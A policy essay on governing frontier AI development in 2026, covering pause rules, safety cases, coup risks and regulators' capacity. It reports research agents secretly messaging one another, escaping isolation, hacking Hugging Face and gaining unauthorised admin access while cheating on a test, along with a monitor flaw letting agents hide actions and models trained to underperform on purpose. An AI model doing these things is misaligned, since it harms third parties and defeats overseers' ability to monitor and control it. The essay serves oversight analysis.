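When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules required new tests after each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's required them after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. During a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. Staff should have to report an ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, so that the leadership has time to act.

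To halt a run, an employee would tell a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board a few hours later. A spy or a disgruntled employee could also use this process to stop the work. Requiring senior approval for a longer pause limits the damage, and an hour of lost training is a small loss compared with a disaster.

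Before a restart, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would also need one before and after pretraining, before using a model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. The board would need a supermajority to approve. If four of five members had to vote in favor, any two could block a restart. The board judges only technical safety, so a halt that the president orders during a diplomatic crisis needs a separate rule. A cautious rule would require both the president and the board to agree before training resumes.

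The board would also have to add up the risks it accepts, because an acceptable limit for each step can be far too high for the whole project. If the board allows a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each of four checkpoints for each of ten models, the total chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. Tests are unreliable, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. She concludes that long pauses are likely. The danger is that a president who wanted quick results would change the rules rather than accept the delay.

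### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents were mostly supposed to work separately and without internet access. In May some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May.

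A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the overloaded store failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had created a new message board.

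The agents were taking a hacking test in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. While looking for answers elsewhere, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. No one had told them to do this, though OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

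OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reported in August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about a fifth.

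In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

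OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Whether a public laboratory would have done better

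A public laboratory could have contained the agents better by keeping the software store off the internet and accepting slower work, but so could OpenAI. A government would also want to run the same kind of hacking test, to learn what the model could do and perhaps to use the ability against its enemies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a November publication in which OpenAI explained its new monitoring and restrictions. The attack had shown that isolation alone could not contain such capable models, and this would be equally true in a government laboratory.

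OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack a day after tracing it, whereas a classified laboratory might have told only a few members of Congress. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, but state courts generally cannot enforce subpoenas against federal agencies. A foreign victim might also mistake an intrusion by a government's agents for a deliberate attack.

A public laboratory's political leaders might be as reluctant to pause as a company is, because they would fear losing their country's lead over another. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, President Trump would be one of the people who could order a halt. During OpenAI's second pause, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

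Those rules might have helped wherever the agents were. If unauthorised internet access had been on the warning list, the auditors and the board would have heard about it in May. Before the evaluations could resume in July, somebody would have had to show why the agents could not get out again. The rules would have helped less in June, when the staff on call had to judge a warning without knowing what their colleagues had seen a month earlier. The procedure does not depend on who owns the laboratory, and Congress could impose it on a private one.

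### One project or several

Who owns the project matters more when the danger is a person who controls the AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than human experts could let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, but AI systems could replace many of them and follow one person's orders. A project's leaders could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, then use it to build later models with the same loyalty. Or they could keep the best model to themselves and use it for hacking, propaganda and weapons design. Forethought says all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, with much of it installed in armies and governments.

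A single state-controlled project would increase the danger of a coup, because no rival would have the expertise to expose its leaders or a comparable model to use against them. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be. Having several projects would not remove the danger, since a company's executives could also attempt a coup.

The argument for a single project is that several projects would race each other, and each would be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead. One project could set a single threshold for stopping, without fear that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. It could also pool all the chips, build a longer lead over China, and use that lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

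In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought questions how much this would achieve. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the weights. A project that politicians had justified as a race with China would be hard to slow down. Several developers can also watch one another and compete to look responsible. On security, a single project would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

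I find no measurement that would settle the matter, but the two dangers differ in one useful respect.

A government can regulate racing companies and still merge them later if regulation fails, but once it has merged them, it would struggle to recreate an independent rival. This favours keeping several projects for now, but only if the government actually regulates them, and the federal testing duties described earlier are still proposals.

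Forethought also considers a compromise in which one project trains the models, while many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. That would spread the benefits more widely than a single seller would. But the companies would depend on a policy that the project or the government could reverse.

### Safeguards against a takeover

| Safeguard | How it limits a small group | How it can fail |
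|---|---|---|
| Split control | Several people must agree before anyone can run or change the best model | One person appoints them all |
| Review by legislature and courts | Congress can withhold money, and judges can forbid illegal uses | Secrecy keeps both from finding out in time |
| Audit | Experts search models, training data and records for hidden loyalties | Leaders dismiss the auditors or restrict what they may examine |
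| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report illegal orders | Staff fear dismissal, or AI has replaced them |
| Published rules for the model's behaviour | Outsiders know what the model should refuse to do and can test it | Leaders secretly run a version without the rules |
| Allied participation | Other governments can withhold consent or keep their own access to the model | The host country controls the computers and shuts them out |

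Engineers can enforce split control by encrypting the model's weights and dividing the key. In the simplest version, one official holds a random number r and another holds k − r, where k is the key and the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but adding them recovers it. The protection is weaker once the model is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights and whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. Forethought also proposes dividing control of military AI by buying it from several suppliers and letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

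Secret review has a discouraging record. For years a closed court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Judges with full access to an AI project might do better, but they would need technical advisers who did not work for the project.

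Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for audits and says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions are binding, may be the closest model for her proposed board. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the commission that June. A judge later ruled that firing the inspectors was illegal but did not reinstate them. An audit can also fail if its scope is too narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June.

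In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Korbak believes the company dismissed him for raising concerns about its ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI denied this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to outside auditors.

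In a classified laboratory, a disclosure could also be a crime. US law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She would also let staff put technical objections to an independent panel through a representative, so they could remain anonymous.

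Published rules work only if outsiders can check that the model in use is the one they tested. Auditors would need to see the training data, the code and the records of who ran which version. Allied governments could do some of this checking and would be harder for a president to dismiss than his own officials. But each inspector is another person who could leak the weights, so a project that takes concentration of power seriously may have to accept slightly weaker protection against theft.

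Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It thinks they would still help, partly because removing some of them requires other people's consent, and partly because a leader who sees no clear opportunity may never try. Congress has the most influence before it pays for the computers, so it would do best to write the board's powers, the auditors' access and the protection for whistleblowers into the law that funds the project.

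## Building the capacity to oversee private developers

A funding law can bind a public laboratory, but OpenAI, Google and their competitors would keep training models even if the state trained its own. A government therefore still has to supervise these companies if it builds AI itself, and without a public laboratory it has few other ways to protect the public from their mistakes.

Officials first have to find out what a company is training, then get access to the model before release, test it, judge the results, act on them and publish what they found. Even excellent testers can't help if nobody tells them a model exists, and finding a danger achieves little if no one can stop the release.

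| Step | Legal power | Staff | Computing | Information | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is in training | Duty to report large runs and serious incidents | Analysts who can read technical records | Very little | Compute used, planned models, tips from employees | Officials learn of an accident from the news |
| Get access before release | Right to examine the model, or a firm agreement | Negotiators and security engineers | Secure machines or a protected connection | Versions with and without safeguards | The company offers a few days, or only the public version |
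| Test | Permission to attempt dangerous tasks | Evaluators and subject specialists | Enough for thousands of long runs | Complete records of what the model did | Testing finishes after the release |
| Judge the results | Limits set in advance | Senior scientists with no stake in the company | A little, to repeat doubtful tests | The company's own results and safety arguments | Officials move the limit when a model crosses it |
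| Act | Orders to fix, delay or withdraw a model, and fines | Lawyers and investigators | None | Evidence that would persuade a court | The same fault returns in the next model |
| Publish | Duty to report on a fixed timetable | Writers and security reviewers | None | Which details would help an attacker | Reports stop, or only good news appears |

### Three bodies in late 2026

UK AISI has the most experience of testing. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models. Companies give it their models by agreement, and it has no power to stop a release. It publishes some of its results. In November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-launch tests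 of the model. Publicly known tricks got past its safeguards in most cases.

That American counterpart, now called CAISI, began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and told it to seek voluntary agreements with developers and to assess foreign systems as well (Capacity, *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*).

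CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and has struggled to keep a director. ABC News reported in November that a director appointed in April lasted only days and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the parent agency, is acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, and Congress began asking why in August.

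The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. EU governments insisted on at least one expert from each member state. Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that such quotas would make it harder to choose people with hands-on knowledge of advanced models.

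| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | $10 million a year, perhaps 30 staff | 140 staff, 40 of them on safety |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it during an investigation |
| Power over a company | None | None | Can order changes, restrict a model or fine its maker |
| Publication | Publishes some tests | Had stopped by August 2026 | Can announce action against a company |
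| Main weakness | Depends on companies and Washington for access | Little money and no permanent leader | Disputed authority over models still in testing |

### Finding out what companies are training

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

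OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain why their agents had broken into Hugging Face and three other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before telling the public. They handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). UK AISI could have asked the same questions, but without the power to threaten a fine for a misleading answer.

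Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Even if the courts accept this interpretation, the AI Office gains authority only after containment has failed. It depends on the company or its employees to learn about a dangerous model still inside a laboratory.

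The AI Office has given those employees a secure inbox where they can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build products on another company's model can also file formal complaints about that company.

The US federal government has no general right to this information. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule, and although his new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, he has resisted making safety requirements binding. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strong regulation, wants Congress to question company staff under oath. He would ask which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results, all of which an overseer should already know.

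### Getting access before release

Under an order Trump signed in June, companies can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days to review a model before release. An earlier proposal allowed 90 days, according to the trade site CoinGeek. The order also set up a clearinghouse to assess the risks and security flaws of AI models. Companies may find the review hard to refuse, since the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that same month to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5.

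In October the White House dropped its request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the decision followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long the renewed access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

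A British law requiring UK AISI to examine models before they were sold in Britain might have helped. Washington's request was not legally binding, so such a law would have given a company a reason to refuse it. But the company might instead have released the model everywhere except Britain.

The AI Office has a legal right of access to AI models. Detailed rules on the technical arrangements and the choice of outside experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office normally asks for information first and examines the model if the answers are inadequate. Its testers may therefore not see a model until long after its public release.

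### Testing the model and judging the results

Thirty days is not long to look for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the behaviour appears in 1 run in 1,000 on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If each run lasts eight hours, 3,000 runs take 24,000 hours. To finish in 20 days, the testers would have to keep 50 copies of the model running day and night, and repeat this for each kind of danger.

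Somebody also has to read the records. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told AP that if a test of a flight-booking agent only checks whether the booking is correct, it can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Virkkunen says evaluation is becoming harder and takes more expertise and time, so the AI Office sent companies guidance on outside evaluations along with its questions.

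The testers then need a limit to compare the results with. No test directly measures the casualties or financial damage that Anthropic's draft bill uses as its threshold. A rule such as "the model must not break into a copy of a hospital network in more than one run in a hundred" is easier to apply. A company could train its model to pass a test it knew about, so officials should publish the limit and keep the exact tasks secret.

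### Acting on the results and publishing them

The EU can order a company to correct a fault and, in serious cases, restrict its model. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

A US Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could treat one such penalty as a minor expense. An order to stop using a system could hurt much more than a fine, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security.

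Officials also have to be willing to use their powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to act early, thought the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), which quoted her in July, also described the political risk of enforcement. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

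By late November the Commission was still gathering information about the AI incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders, scientists including Stuart Russell joined three advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament in calling for full enforcement, up to removing models from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, as Uuk reported. Verification is probably the more urgent request, because penalties for false declarations are unlikely to deter companies if officials cannot detect them.

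The American car-safety agency crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. By contrast, outsiders can't tell from CAISSI's silence whether it has found nothing, has told companies about problems privately, or has done little testing. Testers have to keep some details secret, such as a working method of getting a model to help with a weapon, but they could still publish which dangers they looked for, how long they had to test, and whether the company fixed what they found.

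### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. The team and the auditor will send reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

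The White House and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have any standards to audit against. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

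Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around the start of February. Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, said the force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself, MeriTalk reported.

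### Inside or outside the executive

All three testing bodies belong to the executive, and CAISI is moving closer to the president. Two former officials told AP that its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. CNA reported that a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department justified moving the centre's leadership. This argument has some merit, since a test result that arrives a week before a release has to reach decision-makers quickly. Being close to the president might also bring the centre more money.

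The danger is that the same people would decide what the public hears. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the White House buried detailed reopening guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and later placed two political appointees at the agency, as AP's *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info* reported.

Making an agency formally independent may not be enough to prevent this. The head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, had a term that ran until 2029, and the law allowed the president to dismiss him only for cause. Trump fired him in 2025 without giving a cause. According to *Whistleblowers shun office that’s supposed to protect them* (Cohen, 2025), whistleblowers then began turning to Congress and the press instead.

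Congress could instead require CAISSI to send each report to the White House and to members of both parties in Congress on the same day, then publish a version by a fixed date. A president could break that law, but people outside the White House would already have the report. Testing by a foreign body such as UK AISI adds some protection too, because Washington cannot edit the institute's findings, although it can try to deny it access to models.

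### Government testers or private auditors

New state laws also use auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Private firms can usually pay more and expand faster than a government. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked AP what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators.

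The government could check the work of private auditors. An auditor depends on fees from the companies it examines, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could cost it much of its income. Suppose officials repeat one audit in five, chosen at random, and always find any serious fault the auditor concealed. An auditor that hid faults in ten audits would have only about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁰). A fairly small public team could therefore deter a larger private auditing industry from hiding faults, provided the team's own tests were good enough. The government could also choose the auditors and collect their fees from the companies, so that developers could not pick lenient auditors.

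Unlike most private firms, government testers can also use secret intelligence about weapons and compare results from every company, including results that competitors would not want an auditor to share.

### Whether companies can police themselves

There is a reasonable case for self-regulation. A company's staff can watch a model throughout training, while an outside tester may see it for a few weeks. Companies can also change their rules to keep pace with the technology, whereas the AI Act is hard to apply to models that escape during testing. Kupor points to existing product-liability law and argues that slowing down at home would not stop foreign competitors. In 2025 Google asked the US government to develop voluntary evaluations and avoid overbroad disclosure requirements, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

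Leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, but three years later their agents were breaking into other organisations' computers. A law might not have prevented that either, but it could have given officials a right to investigate. Companies can also restrict what outside evaluators see, stop using them, or decline to join a voluntary scheme at all. As of July, Meta had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

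Self-regulation also exposes the companies to antitrust claims. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that follow a government standard would be less exposed to such claims.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that developers should have to test for critical national-security risks if there was evidence of them. Developers will have to run the daily controls because nobody else can. But a company that discovers a fault a week before a launch has a reason to call it minor, so someone outside the company should have the right to check.

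### Judging models without training them

A chemist doesn't need to know how to train a chatbot to tell whether its recipe for a poison would work, but judging a company's claims about its training methods takes more expertise. For example, according to Wiblin, OpenAI says it has evidence that using "looped transformers" did not make its models much harder to monitor. Looped transformers pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning before they write anything down. To check OpenAI's claim, an overseer would need to know which experiments could expose a problem and whether the company had run them.

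Testers sometimes need to retrain a model as well. In a 2025 exercise by UK AISI, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart from normal models. Briefly retraining the underperforming models on correct answers brought out their hidden ability, but the same retraining sometimes improved the normal models too.

An overseer therefore needs some staff who have trained models, and enough chips to adjust existing models and build small ones, but it doesn't need its own frontier model. It should also test its skill regularly by having one team plant a fault in a model and another team try to find it.

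### Funding CAISSI through the new Congress

CAISSI cannot afford much of this on its present budget. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

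He suggests putting money for CAISSI into bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs $100 million a year, which would be a tiny part of such a bill. Wiblin doubts that such measures will be enough, because he also wants a law that slows the development of the most capable models.

Congress could attach conditions to the money, including a deadline for publishing test results and a right to see models before release. Without these conditions, a larger budget might give the White House better private advice while the public learned no more than it does now.
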